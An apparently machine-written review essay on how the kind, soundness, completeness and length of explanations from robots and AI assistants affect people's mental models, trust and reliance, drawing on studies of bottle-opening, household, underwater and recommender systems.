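# How the Content and Length of Explanations Affect Understanding of Robots and AI Assistants

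## What counts as explaining a machine's behaviour, and how is understanding measured?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions towards a goal, such as a robot, a self-driving car or a software agent. An explanation from such a system is a message that tells a person why it acted as it did, or how it came to act that way. *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) recounts that designers were already building explanations into expert systems, rule-based programs that gave specialist advice, in the 1980s. Today the topic also includes AI assistants, which are chat programs that run on large language models (systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text). Researchers want to know what an explanation should contain, and how much of it people need, to predict the system, notice its mistakes and rely on it only when it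 is right.

### One action, three explanations

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses a small example of a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a program that stores its goals, beliefs and plans explicitly. The agent has the goal of getting coffee and three ways to do so. Kitchen coffee is free but poor, and requires a staff card. A colleague, Ann, has better coffee in her office, but she has to be there. The shop's coffee is good but costs money. In this case Ann is out, the agent has money, and both its own staff card and a colleague's are available. The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets the coffee.

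Suppose that an office robot runs this program, and someone asks why it fetched its card. It could give any of these answers:

- "I wanted coffee from the kitchen."
- "I wanted coffee from the kitchen. I had a card of my own, a staff card was available, and Ann was not in her office. I would rather use my own card than a colleague's, and I prefer kitchen coffee to shop coffee."
- "My program started at the goal 'get coffee' and tested the condition on each of three plans. The office plan failed. The kitchen and shop plans passed, and the kitchen plan ranked higher. That plan begins with getting a staff card. Two ways of getting one passed their tests, my own card ranked higher, and the program ran that action."

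The answer with several reasons contains all six factors that Winikoff's method produces for this action, and the one-line answer contains only one. The step-by-step answer follows the program down its tree of goals and plans. Ranking the three answers by length would hide more important differences between them.

### Kind, soundness, completeness and length

Explanations differ in the kind of content they give. A reason explanation accounts for an action by the system's goals, beliefs and preferences, such as wanting coffee from the kitchen. Winikoff chose this form because earlier research had found that people explain their own choices this way. A mechanistic explanation describes the process that produced the action, such as planning steps, sensor signals or computations, and need not be in words. In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds and colleagues (2019) used human demonstrations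 to train a robot to open medicine bottles. The researchers wrote in Smithsonian Magazine that the robot could show its steps one by one as symbols, display what its gripper was sensing, or give a written summary afterwards.

Explanations of the same kind can differ in how true they are and how much they cover. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) describes these differences with two terms from formal logic, soundness and completeness, and applies them to a music recommender. Soundness is how far each statement in an explanation is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"). An explanation that describes a weighted sum of many features as a few simple rules is therefore less sound. Completeness is how much of the system, or of the causes of a decision, the explanation covers ("the whole truth"), so listing only some of the similar listeners behind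 a song recommendation makes an explanation less complete.

An explanation's completeness and soundness can vary separately. If the coffee robot leaves out Ann's absence, its answer is less complete but still true. If it says "the kitchen was nearest", the answer is unsound, because its program doesn't measure distance. This false answer is as short as a true one and sounds just as reasonable.

Soundness also depends on where an explanation comes from. Winikoff's method takes the reasons from the same tree that selected the action. For underwater vehicles, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, instead had an expert watch videos of missions and talk through what the vehicle was doing, then turned that commentary into a tree of possible reasons. This method is attractive because it works for any control software, including deep neural networks, but the truth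 of its explanations depends on whether the expert interpreted the vehicle's behaviour correctly.

The same study shows how loosely researchers use these terms. A terse explanation for why a vehicle is spiralling up is that it is fixing its position by GPS. A detailed one adds that it is doing so at the start of a survey, to improve the data. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues label the terse version "low soundness", but by Kulesza and colleagues' definition, both versions are equally sound if both are true, and the detailed one is more complete. Anyone comparing results across experiments therefore has to look at the messages as well as the labels.

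A shorter message can explain more than a longer one. Kumar and Edan (2025), in *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI*, programmed a robot arm to sort cubes onto shelves and report errors at four levels of explanation. They varied the amount of detail about the error separately from the justification for it. With more detail and no justification, the arm reported, "Error, I am unable to put the item on the shelf". With less detail but a justification, it reported, "Error due to incorrect item. Swap the cube". The second message is three words shorter but gives both the cause and the remedy.

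Many designs change these properties together. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) describes a robot that narrates its work in three modes. Alert mode reports only what needs the user's attention, info mode gives a summary in several sentences without numbers or part names, and debug mode includes every observation, internal state and plan, with numerical values. From alert to debug, the text grows longer, covers more and becomes more technical. If people understood the robot better in debug mode, a designer could not tell from the comparison alone which of these changes had helped.

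### Mental models, trust and reliance

Explanations are supposed to improve a person's mental model, the picture of a system that they use to predict what it will do. Kulesza and colleagues distinguish functional models, which cover what a system does and how to use it, from structural models, which cover how and why it works. A novice who knows that a computer keeps typed text only after someone clicks "save" has a functional model, and can predict that switching it off too early will lose the work. A functional model of the coffee robot might be that it goes to the shop when Ann is out and there is no staff card. Someone with a structural model knows that the program tests conditions before it ranks plans. They can also work out new cases, such as that the robot will pass Ann's office by even when she is in it if a faulty sensor reports her as absent.

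Understanding a system, trusting it and relying on it are different things. Trust is an attitude towards a system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is what a person does with a system's output or action, whether they accept, override, watch or ignore it. Trust and reliance often rise and fall together, but not always. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, add that a person may have to rely on a system they have little trust in.

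Reliance is appropriate when a person accepts the system when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Overreliance means accepting it when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Raees and Papangelis adopt a stricter definition, which also requires the person to be able to tell good advice from bad and to act on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from a system that is nearly always right will make few mistakes but does not meet this definition, because they cannot tell when the system is wrong.

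### What the measures can and cannot show

The easiest way to measure understanding is to ask people about it. The satisfaction scale of Hoffman and colleagues has people rate their agreement with seven statements from 1 to 5, including one that they now know how the tool works. Such ratings matter to designers because people who find explanations useless may stop reading them, but the ratings do not test what people know. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) reports a study of 200 people in which how predictable a program felt had almost no correlation with how well people predicted it (r = 0.05). The "mental model" scores in the underwater-vehicle study do not test knowledge either, since they are people's ratings of whether the explanations had increased their understanding.

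Trust questionnaires are also self-reports, and not all of them measure the same thing. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used one questionnaire on judgements of the robot's performance, such as the percentage of time it was reliable, and another on the experience of working beside it, such as whether its way of moving caused unease. The Muir questionnaire, printed in *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), includes an item on how far the robot's behaviour can be predicted from moment to moment, so a higher score may partly reflect a feeling of understanding.

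A prediction task tests a person's mental model of the machine. Schuff and colleagues showed people 20 sentences from invented restaurant reviews, each with a simple program's verdict of "positive" or "negative", and then asked them to predict its verdict on new sentences. The program handled negation badly and had labelled "Wasn't good..." as positive, so people had to learn its faults rather than rely on their own judgement of the reviews. *Micro-entries* (2020) notes that a correct prediction does not show that someone knows the cause of the behaviour. Asking people how confident they are and what their reasons are helps with this, but requires more analysis.

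Scoring predictions as simply right or wrong also throws information away. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, in *Loss in Value*, used a finer score for an agent that plays an enlarged form of tic-tac-toe:

*loss in value = agent's rating of its own move − agent's rating of the move the person predicted*

Suppose the agent rates its chosen move at 60 and two others at 58 and 10. Under the finer score, a person who predicts the move rated 58 loses 2 points and a person who predicts the move rated 10 loses 50, although right-or-wrong scoring marks both wrong. The researchers compared two versions of an explanation with 69 people and 17 predictions. The versions differed visibly on one prediction under right-or-wrong scoring and on six under the finer score (taken as an absolute value). On three of those six, one version had misled people. It displayed the agent's five best moves from the previous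 turn, and people kept choosing from that list after the game had changed direction.

How well people predict an AI's answers may not show how well they make decisions with its help. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals with explanations from a simulated AI that judged fat content. The explanation was either a set of similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. When 183 people predicted the AI's answer, they were right 64% of the time with either form. In a separate experiment, 65 people used the AI's advice and explanations to judge the meals themselves. When the advice was wrong, they answered correctly in 63% of cases with similar meals but only 48% with ingredient lists, the form they trusted more. The researchers suspect that the results differed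 because people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but can skip it when making their own decision.

Researchers can test error-spotting more directly. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of user studies, includes failure prediction, in which people say when they expect a model to be wrong. In a "glitch detector" task, people look for faults that researchers have planted in an explanation. Both tasks come close to what a robot's supervisor has to do. But a person who flags everything will catch every error, so researchers have to report the number of false alarms alongside the number of errors caught.

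Studies of reliance record what people do with advice. The agreement fraction is the share of decisions that match the advice, and the switch fraction is the share that people change after seeing it. For numerical answers, "weight of advice" measures how far people move towards the system's figure. None of these says whether the advice was right. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that went further and measured appropriate reliance, and in 20 of them people gave their own answer before they saw the advice. Researchers can then calculate two more informative shares:

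- Of the cases where the person started wrong and the advice was right, how often did the person switch?
- Of the cases where the person started right and the advice was wrong, how often did the person hold firm?

Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people decide better when they have to commit to an answer first, so people may overrely less in experiments that use this procedure than in everyday use.

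These measures also require a clear piece of advice and a clear moment of decision. A person watching a robot may have no first answer to record, only a choice between letting it continue and stepping in. Ibrahim and colleagues note that users of AI assistants may adopt one sentence and discard the next, and that their reliance builds up over many turns. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined records of real conversations and found that 28.7% of 368,644 relevant user replies asked for support or disputed the assistant's answer. In the other replies, users carried on without doing either. The records do not show whether the answers were right or whether those users checked them elsewhere.

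Studies measure time and workload to find out how much an explanation demands of people. The usual workload questionnaire, NASA-TLX, covers mental and physical demand, time pressure, effort, success and frustration. Lower figures don't always mean an improvement. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) warns that a short trial with few actions may have failed early. In the restaurant-review study, people who took longer tended to predict the program's behaviour somewhat better.

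### A worked example of reliance

Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a user accepts or rejects each answer. The user judges correctly by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. The designers then add an explanation, and the user's behaviour changes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 72 | 78 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
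| All answers accepted (of 100) | 80 | 94 |
| Correct judgments (of 100) | 84 | 82 |

Before the explanation, the user judges 84 of the 100 answers correctly, accepting 72 right ones and rejecting 12 wrong ones. Afterwards the user judges 82 correctly, accepting 78 right ones and rejecting 4 wrong ones. Agreement has risen by 14 percentage points, and scores on a trust questionnaire might well have risen with it, but the user makes more mistakes, so higher trust or agreement is not a success by itself. Underreliance has fallen from 10% of right answers to 2.5%, while overreliance has doubled from 40% of wrong answers to 80%. A person who accepted all 100 answers without reading them would judge 80 correctly, so the user's checking added only 4 correct judgments before the explanation and 2 after it.

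The total of correct judgments depends on how often the system errs. If the user kept the same acceptance rates with a system that was right in 90 of 100 cases, correct judgments would rise from 87 to about 90. The break-even point is a system accuracy of about 84%. The total also counts both kinds of mistake equally, though they are rarely equally serious for a robot near people or an assistant giving medical advice. Studies therefore need to report separately how often users accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

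## Do people understand a robot better from its reasons or from its mechanism?

Most proposals for robots that give reasons start from how people explain one another's behaviour. According to Malle's *Folk Theory of Mind* (2005), people first judge whether a behaviour was intentional. For unintentional behaviour, such as tripping on a step, they name causes. For intentional behaviour, they usually give reasons, which are the beliefs, desires and "valuings" (likes and dislikes) that the person considered when deciding to act. Malle estimates that reasons make up about 80% of explanations for intentional actions. The rest describe the background to the reasons, or whatever made the action possible.

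Knobe and Malle (2002), in *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior*, use the example of Jessie, who punishes her son. Someone who explains this by saying that Jessie thought he had broken the window is giving her reason. Calling her a tyrant instead gives background, since her character may have led her to punish him but she did not consider it when she decided.

Reasons can explain a lot in a few words. Malle notes that listeners expect a person's beliefs and desires to fit together and make the action sensible, so a speaker can mention one and leave the others out. "She thought she was late" is enough to explain why someone rushed off, because the listener assumes she wanted to be on time. The belief explains her hurry even if she was actually early.

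The choice of reason also matters. Knobe and Malle report six studies with over 600 people and over 5,000 explanations. People explaining their own actions gave far more beliefs than desires, while people explaining someone else's gave slightly more desires. This is probably because an observer can often guess what a person wants, but rarely knows what that person has noticed or which alternatives they considered. Someone watching the coffee robot can guess that it is after coffee, but not that it found Ann's office empty, so that belief is more useful for the robot to mention.

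### Extending the theory to robots

De Graaf and Malle applied this theory to machines. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), they argue that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf cite evidence that people talk about robots' behaviour in those terms. They contrast reasons with formats such as decision trees, which engineers need to trace and verify software.

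Thellman and de Graaf point out that the theory recommends reasons only for a robot's intentional actions, and causes for its accidents. If a robot drops a cup while clearing a table, for example, it should say that its grip slipped, because its goal of clearing the table doesn't explain the drop.

The brevity of reasons also carries a risk, because listeners fill the gaps with what they know about people. Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video in which someone tried to deceive Pepper, a humanoid robot, by moving a ball from under one cup to another while the robot was looking away. 19% of viewers put the robot's behaviour down to a belief that the person was deceiving it, although robots arguably have no such beliefs about other people's intentions. Viewers who made this mistake were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation task. A robot's statement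 that "I thought the ball was under the blue cup" may be true and still encourage people to imagine that the robot has a much richer mind.

People seem to value purposes when they judge explanations of machines. In *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025), Albrecht and colleagues asked 54 people to explain what a vehicle did in 14 driving scenarios, and also collected ratings of explanations. People rated explanations that gave a purpose higher than counterfactual ones, which describe what would have happened if something had been different. The more an explanation seemed to give a purpose, the better and more trustworthy people found it, and no other feature predicted these ratings as well. It made no difference whether a person or a computer was driving. These ratings don't show whether hearing a purpose helps people predict what the car will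 do.

### The bottle-opening robot

*A tale of two explanations* did test prediction. Edmonds and colleagues' robot chose each action by combining two sources. A planner had learned which sequences of actions open a medicine bottle, and a touch model used the forces on the gripper to judge which action should come next. The researchers could display either source while the robot worked.

They assigned 150 people at random to five groups. Everyone watched two videos of the robot with the same bottle, one in which it succeeded and one in which it failed. The groups differed in what appeared beside the video:

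- **No explanation:** only the video.
- **Planning steps:** a live diagram of the robot's plan at each action, such as grasp, push or twist.
- **Force display:** a live picture of the gripper, coloured from green for no force to red for strong force.
- **Steps and forces:** both live displays together.
- **Text summary:** a short written account at the end of the video of why the robot had succeeded or failed, naming the key actions.

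People then rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. Next they watched a new attempt on the same bottle, in segments and without any explanation. After each segment they chose the robot's next action from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The supplement to *A tale of two explanations* gives the averages:

| Group | Trust (0–100) | Next action predicted correctly |
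|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Force display | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |
| Planning steps | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Steps and forces | 82.6 | 64.4% |

Both groups that saw the planning steps scored significantly higher on trust than the group with no explanation, and higher than the group with the text summary. The group that saw only the force display did not differ significantly from the group with no explanation. Adding forces to the planning steps raised the average trust score by less than one point.

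The text summary did better on prediction. People who read it predicted significantly more actions than people who had no explanation, and their accuracy was not significantly different from that of any group with a live display. The summary raised accuracy by 11 percentage points, compared with 16 for the combined display, but its readers trusted the robot about as much as people who had no explanation. Edmonds and colleagues treat prediction accuracy as a second measure of trust because they presume that people trust a machine more if they can predict it, but the text group's results count against that presumption.

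The text summary and the combined display may still differ in effect, even though the difference between them was not significant. Each group had only about 30 people, and scores varied widely within groups. The combined display's 5-point lead in prediction is compatible with a true difference anywhere from about 6 points worse to about 16 points better. The text summary's gain over no explanation is also tentative. Five groups can be paired in ten ways, and a strict correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005. The two prediction gains from planning steps meet that standard (p = 0.002 and 0.004), but the text summary's gain (p = 0.036) and the differences in trust do not.

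### Problems of interpretation

The words "functional" and "mechanistic" can mislead in this experiment. Edmonds and colleagues call the planning steps mechanistic because they show behaviour as a process, and the force display functional because it shows the effects of actions. Other researchers might call both displays mechanistic, since both describe the process behind an action, one through the plan and the other through sensor signals. Neither states what the robot believed or wanted. The experiment therefore compares an explanation based on actions with one based on forces, and provides little evidence about whether reasons work better than mechanisms.

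The displays also differed in format, detail and timing. The planning steps appeared in a diagram that covered every action and updated as the robot worked, while the summary described only the important actions, in words, after the robot had finished. Edmonds and colleagues suggest that the planning steps produced more trust because they were detailed and closely timed to the robot's actions. That may be right, but separating detail from timing would require a written list of every step, shown afterwards, and separating timing from format would require a live spoken summary.

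The form of the prediction test may have favoured the planning steps too. The answer options included push, twist, pull and grasp, which are the names of steps in the robot's plan. People who had watched the plan had therefore already practised dividing the robot's movements into these steps, unlike people who had watched colours change on a gripper. Since the new attempt used the same bottle, a person could also score well by remembering the sequence. The test does not show whether anyone could have predicted the robot's behaviour with a different kind of cap.

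Every group saw the robot succeed once and fail once, so the displays raised trust without any difference in the robot's performance. The planning steps, which people found most convincing, also gave an incomplete account of why the robot succeeds or fails. Across five bottles, the robot did better with the planner and the touch model together than with either alone. On the bottle with the most complex lock, where the robot had to pinch particular points on the lid, the touch model alone did better than the planner alone. A supervisor who had seen only the planning steps would know the order of the actions but might not suspect that a weak grip could make them fail.

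### Goals, beliefs or both

Designers of a robot that gives reasons still have to choose which reasons it gives. In *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024) compared beliefs with goals. "Goals" is the usual term in AI for what Malle calls desires. They described 28 actions of a household robot to people in the UK and analysed answers from 468 of them. Each action came with one explanation, which gave the robot's belief, its goal, both, or only a restatement of the action. For "The robot prepared a meal", the belief explanation was that it was close to a usual mealtime. They took the beliefs and goals from a tree of goals and actions like the coffee robot's.

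People rated from 1 to 7 how useful each explanation was for understanding the action. Everyone saw seven explanations of each type, so the total for a type could range from 7 to 49. The median total was 42 for goal and belief together, 38 for beliefs, 36 for goals and 20 for restatements. Beliefs scored significantly higher than goals only after the researchers subtracted each person's rating of restatements, to allow for people who rate everything highly. This agrees with the idea that an observer needs to hear the belief more than the goal, although the advantage is small.

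The combination of a goal and a belief was the top choice, or tied for top, for 64% of people. People who tend to explain events by the interaction between a person and their surroundings found the combination more useful than others did, which makes sense because a goal describes the robot and a belief usually describes its situation. People who saw the robot as more autonomous gave higher ratings to beliefs and to the combination, but not to goals alone. People who were anxious about the robot saw less benefit in any kind of reason over a restatement. Enjoying effortful thinking made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected people who enjoy it to prefer beliefs.

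People with a more positive attitude to the robot gave higher ratings to every type of explanation, even restatements, which contain no new information, so usefulness ratings partly reflect how much people like the robot. Kopecka and colleagues ran the study as an online survey, in which nobody watched a robot or had to predict what one would do. The combined explanation also contained more information than either of its parts, so its advantage could come from combining a goal with a belief or from the extra information.

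Restatements are not always so unhelpful. In *Effects of a Social Robot's Self-Explanations* (2020), people judged a social robot's behaviours, some of them surprising or undesirable. The behaviour seemed more understandable and desirable when the robot stated its action, by about as much as when it gave a reason, and doing both helped more. The two results are compatible if people in this study were unsure what the robot was doing, so that its statement told them something new. People in the household survey had just read what the robot did. Observers who can't tell what a robot is doing may need to be told before a reason can help them.

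### When a robot departs from its instructions

Reasons matter most when a robot does something other than what its user asked. In *REX*, Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024) had 162 people in the United States read about a household robot that could not carry out a request as given. In one story, a user asks the robot to put groceries on the kitchen counter, but someone else in the household has told it to keep the counter clear because of painting. The robot puts the groceries on the kitchen table instead.

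Each person read one of six stories in four versions. In one version the robot did nothing and gave no explanation. In the other three it carried out the same substitute action with an increasingly informative explanation. For the groceries, the least informative would be that the request conflicted with an existing rule. The next would add what the rule was and why it existed, and the fullest would also say why the robot had chosen the table. The researchers classified people's written answers about whether the action was appropriate and the explanation helpful:

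| Version | Action appropriate | Explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|
| No action, no explanation | 24.6% | 13.5% |
| Substitute action, type of conflict | 47.5% | 58.0% |
| Substitute action, reason for the conflict | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| Substitute action, reasons for the conflict and the substitute | 76.5% | 93.2% |

The least informative explanation was true and easy to read, but in 45.8% of responses to it, people said it was not enough for them to fully accept what the robot had done. One person wanted to know which rules the request had broken. Trust and satisfaction were significantly higher with either of the more informative explanations. Approval of the robot's behaviour rose from 47.5% to 76.5% as the explanations became more informative, although the behaviour was the same in all three versions.

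All of these explanations gave reasons, so the results do not show that reasons work better than mechanisms. They suggest that a reason has to include the fact the user lacks. A user who has just asked the robot to put the groceries on the counter knows what it was trying to do, but not that someone is painting there. If the robot says "Your request conflicted with a rule", the user learns that something caused a conflict, but not what it was.

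People still objected to some of the robot's actions when it gave more informative reasons. In one story, the robot could not walk the dogs, so it opened the back door to let them out, and 65% of people thought this was inappropriate. In another, it could not clean the kitchen table, so it cleaned the counter instead, based on the user's usual routine. This time 37% objected, and some found it unsettling that the robot knew their routine. An honest reason can lower people's opinion of a robot by revealing something they dislike. That information helps users decide what the robot should be allowed to do, even though it would lower the robot's score on a satisfaction questionnaire.

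In 24% of responses to the two more informative versions, people also said that the explanations had given them a better idea of what the robot could do and how to word future requests. Lee and colleagues did not test whether they were right. One person planned to give vaguer instructions because "The robot seems capable of knowing what is best to do". That is a lot to conclude from how a robot handled one request, and it could easily lead to overreliance.

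In *Influence of Different Explanation Types on Robot-Related Human Factors* (2024), Eder, Konczol and colleagues compared how six types of explanation for a robot's navigation affected trust, satisfaction, situation awareness, likeability, understandability and perceived usefulness. Explanations based on constraints generally did well on all six measures, and apologies did poorly on all six. A constraint, such as a blocked corridor that forces a detour, is a fact about the robot's situation that a bystander may not know, while an apology only acknowledges the inconvenience.

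### Which description helped with what

Only the experiment with the bottle-opening robot measured understanding by how well people could predict the robot's actions. Showing its planning steps live clearly improved predictions. A written summary of its actions seemed to help too, though the evidence was weaker, and showing the gripper forces alone had no clear effect. The live steps also raised trust, but the summary did not. The household studies relied on people's own judgements. In those studies, giving both a goal and a belief seemed the most useful way to explain ordinary actions, and people were more willing to accept an unexpected action when they were told the specific facts behind it. Designers can reasonably use these results to choose explanations that people will find helpful, but the results don't yet show that reasons make a robot more predictable than a description of its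 mechanism would.

The answer probably depends on what a person has to predict. Someone who knows the bottle robot's sequence of steps can say what it will do next with a familiar cap. A robot's reasons may be more useful for predicting its choices in new circumstances, such as what the coffee robot will do without a staff card. To predict a fault in a sensor or gripper, a person would need to know something about the mechanism. A direct test would give people either reasons or a mechanistic account of the same robot, matched in length and timing, and then ask them to predict its next steps, its choices in new situations and its failures.

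## Is it better to give fewer reasons or less detail about each?

A designer can shorten an explanation by leaving out some reasons or by saying less about each one. Leaving out reasons makes the explanation less complete, while saying less about each one makes it less sound only if the shorter wording is no longer true. For example, the coffee robot could give only two of its six reasons for fetching its card, or give all six but shorten "Ann was not in her office" to "Ann was out".

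The experimental evidence generally favours keeping the reasons and cutting detail, as long as the explanation stays true and includes the fact that made the difference. This evidence is limited because the two experiments that compared these choices most directly were small and had conflicting results about detail.

### Novices and a music recommender

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 17 people with no background in computer science. Each person listened to up to eight songs that a working prototype had picked for them. The prototype found listeners with similar tastes and chose artists from those listeners' lists. It then predicted which songs the person would like using 100 decision trees, which are sequences of tests on features such as loudness and tempo. The participants had printed explanations in front of them, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the system had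 recommended it.

There were four versions of the explanation:

| Version | How it explained the choice of song | Similar listeners shown | System's certainty | Flow chart of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and sound | A sample of the 100 real trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium | One tree that imitated the 100 | 10 | Yes | No |
| Sound but incomplete | A sample of the 100 real trees | 5 | No | No |
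| Complete but oversimplified | One test on one feature | 15 | Yes | Yes |

The researchers scored each person's mental model by subtracting the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. They counted statements from the session and from a questionnaire at the end. A statement was correct if it named a feature that the recommender used and incorrect if it named one that the recommender lacked, such as the tone of the singer's voice. Someone with eight correct statements and five incorrect ones would score the same as someone with three correct and none incorrect, although their mental models would be quite different.

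The researchers expected the complete and sound version to overload people and the medium version to work best. Instead, people with the complete and sound version got three of the top four scores (the highest was 8.4), and most people with the medium version scored near the bottom. Only people with the complete and sound version correctly described how the system chose songs.

Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness. People with either of the two most complete versions named more correct features than the others (5.5 on average, against 4.3) and fewer incorrect ones (4.6 against 6.3). People with the sound but incomplete version had some of the worst scores. The researchers suspect that the real trees were so complex that they distracted people from everything else. As evidence, they report that people who saw the real trees looked at the flow chart about half as often as people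 who saw the single test. But half of the people who saw the real trees had no flow chart, which could explain the difference.

Oversimplifying also had drawbacks. People who saw only one feature for each song reported the most mental demand and gave the three lowest trust scores. One of them could not understand why the explanation kept mentioning loudness and never energy or anything else. Yet this group also rated the explanations best for their benefits relative to the effort. Kulesza and colleagues therefore advise designers to reduce soundness before completeness if users find a full explanation too much work. That advice is risky if users notice the simplification and stop believing what they read.

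A complete explanation may not seem complete to its readers. Every participant at some point assumed that the recommender used information it did not have, although one of the sheets listed all its features. It might help to tell people plainly that nothing besides the listed features affected the decision.

### Experts and underwater vehicles

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues tested explanations on 21 people who worked with software for underwater vehicles, with seven people for each of three versions. Everyone watched three videos of missions in which an operator typed questions into a chat window. In one exchange, the operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up. The system does not yet have enough data to be sure, so it marks each possible reason "medium confidence":

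| Version | First answer | Average self-rated understanding (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Several terse reasons | It is fixing its position by GPS, or moving to its safe depth | 5.86 |
| Several detailed reasons | It is fixing its position by GPS at the start of a survey, to improve the data, or moving to its safe depth of 5 metres | 5.31 |
| One detailed reason | It is fixing its position by GPS at the start of a survey, to improve the data | 5.00 |

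When the operator asks again later, the system confirms the GPS fix with high confidence in all three versions.

The scores in the table are averages over all three videos. They combine two ratings of how much the explanations had improved people's understanding, one for how the vehicles work and one for what the vehicles were doing. Explanations with several terse reasons scored significantly higher than either of the other versions. They also had the highest ratings for satisfaction and for being worth reading, while explanations with several detailed reasons produced the most trust, but none of these differences was significant.

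The list of reasons was useful here partly because it showed that the system was uncertain. In one video, the most likely reason changed as new data arrived. People who had seen several reasons already knew about the alternatives, but to people who had seen only one, the system seemed to have changed its mind. The researchers suggest that this may be why the group shown one reason trusted the vehicle least. The coffee robot's six reasons, however, are all true at once, so it could give only two of them without having to contradict itself later.

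### Why the two experiments disagree about detail

In both experiments, the explanations that covered more did better, but the results on detail differed. The novices did best with the most detailed description of the song choice, while the experts preferred brief reasons.

One difference is that the terse reasons for the vehicle's behaviour were still true, while the one-feature account of the recommender was false, because the system used many features. Perhaps leaving out true detail helps people but replacing it with something false does not.

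The experts also needed less detail. Before the videos, they had rated their understanding of such vehicles at more than 6 out of 7, so they probably already knew why a vehicle would fix its position before a survey. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues think the detail in the longer answer may have been redundant for them, or even frustrating. A novice, however, might not know what a GPS fix has to do with spiralling up.

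The experiments also measured different things. The music researchers checked whether people's statements were correct, while the vehicle researchers asked people whether they understood more. An expert might rate terse answers higher because they are pleasant to read, without having learned more from them. The music listeners could also take their time and return to earlier sheets, whereas the experts read messages beside a display of a mission in progress. Because these factors all changed together, we can't separate their effects using either experiment.

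The two experiments had only 17 and 21 people, too few to settle much. In the music experiment, five people saw the medium version and four saw each of the others. Even if all four versions had worked equally well, there was about a 12% chance that some group would take at least three of the top four places. Kulesza and colleagues called their study qualitative and ran no significance tests. In the vehicle experiment, each version received 21 sets of ratings from only seven people, who each rated three videos. Pooling those ratings makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The ranking also changed during the experiment, and by the last video, people who had seen one detailed reason gave the highest ratings for understanding how the vehicles work.

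### Which facts to keep

A larger experiment shows that the choice of facts can matter more than their number. Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, showed 238 people without special training videos of a simulated inspection robot. In five of the seven videos, the robot failed to complete its mission. People chose what had gone wrong from a list, read the robot's explanation, and then chose again. Each person saw one of five kinds of explanation. The table gives their length for a robot that has stopped because its battery is low, and their effects across all the failures:

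| Content of the explanation | Words | Accuracy after reading | Confidence after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's goal | 11 | Little change | Little change |
| What it could not do | 11 | Slightly lower, not significant | Little change |
| What it could not do, and the cause | 21 | Higher | Higher |
| What it could not do, and the history of the mission | 32 | Slightly lower, not significant | Higher |
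| What it could not do, the cause and the history | 45 | Higher | Higher |

The history described how the robot had set out, followed its path and slowed to a stop. Without the cause, the history made people more confident but no more accurate, so a supervisor who read such an explanation could confidently send help for the wrong fault. People identified the fault significantly better with the 21-word explanation that included the cause than with the 32-word one that left it out.

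History was more useful when combined with the cause. Together they produced the highest trust, significantly higher than explanations that gave only the robot's goal or only what it could not do. However, Robb and colleagues do not report that adding history to the cause made people significantly more accurate. They also note that expert operators might find the longest version too wordy. When a supervisor mainly needs to identify a fault, the cause should come first, and the history can follow if there is time to read it.

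People's preferences also depend on which reasons an explanation contains. In an online survey, 74 people ranked explanations from an imaginary phone assistant that had bought its user a bus ticket, although the user normally walked or cycled home. The explanations combined four kinds of content:

- **Beliefs**, such as that no bicycle was available.
- **Desires**, such as wanting to let the user catch the bus.
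- **Valuings**, such as that the bus was the fastest option and that speed mattered most to the user.
- **Links** between actions, such as that the user needed a ticket to catch the bus.

People most preferred the explanation that combined beliefs with a valuing. An explanation with all four kinds of content and one with only a valuing ranked next, with no significant preference between them despite the difference in length. Explanations with only beliefs, or with beliefs and a desire, ranked last. Including a valuing multiplied the odds that people would prefer an explanation by about 11, compared with about 2.3 for a belief. In the household-robot survey by Kopecka and colleagues, people liked explanations that combined a goal and a belief, but none of the explanations in that survey included why the robot preferred one option to another.

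This result counts against the rule that shorter is better and against limiting explanations to a single reason. The only explanation with a link was less popular, but it was also the longest, so people may have disliked either the link or the length. The survey measured what people preferred and did not test whether they could predict what the assistant would do.

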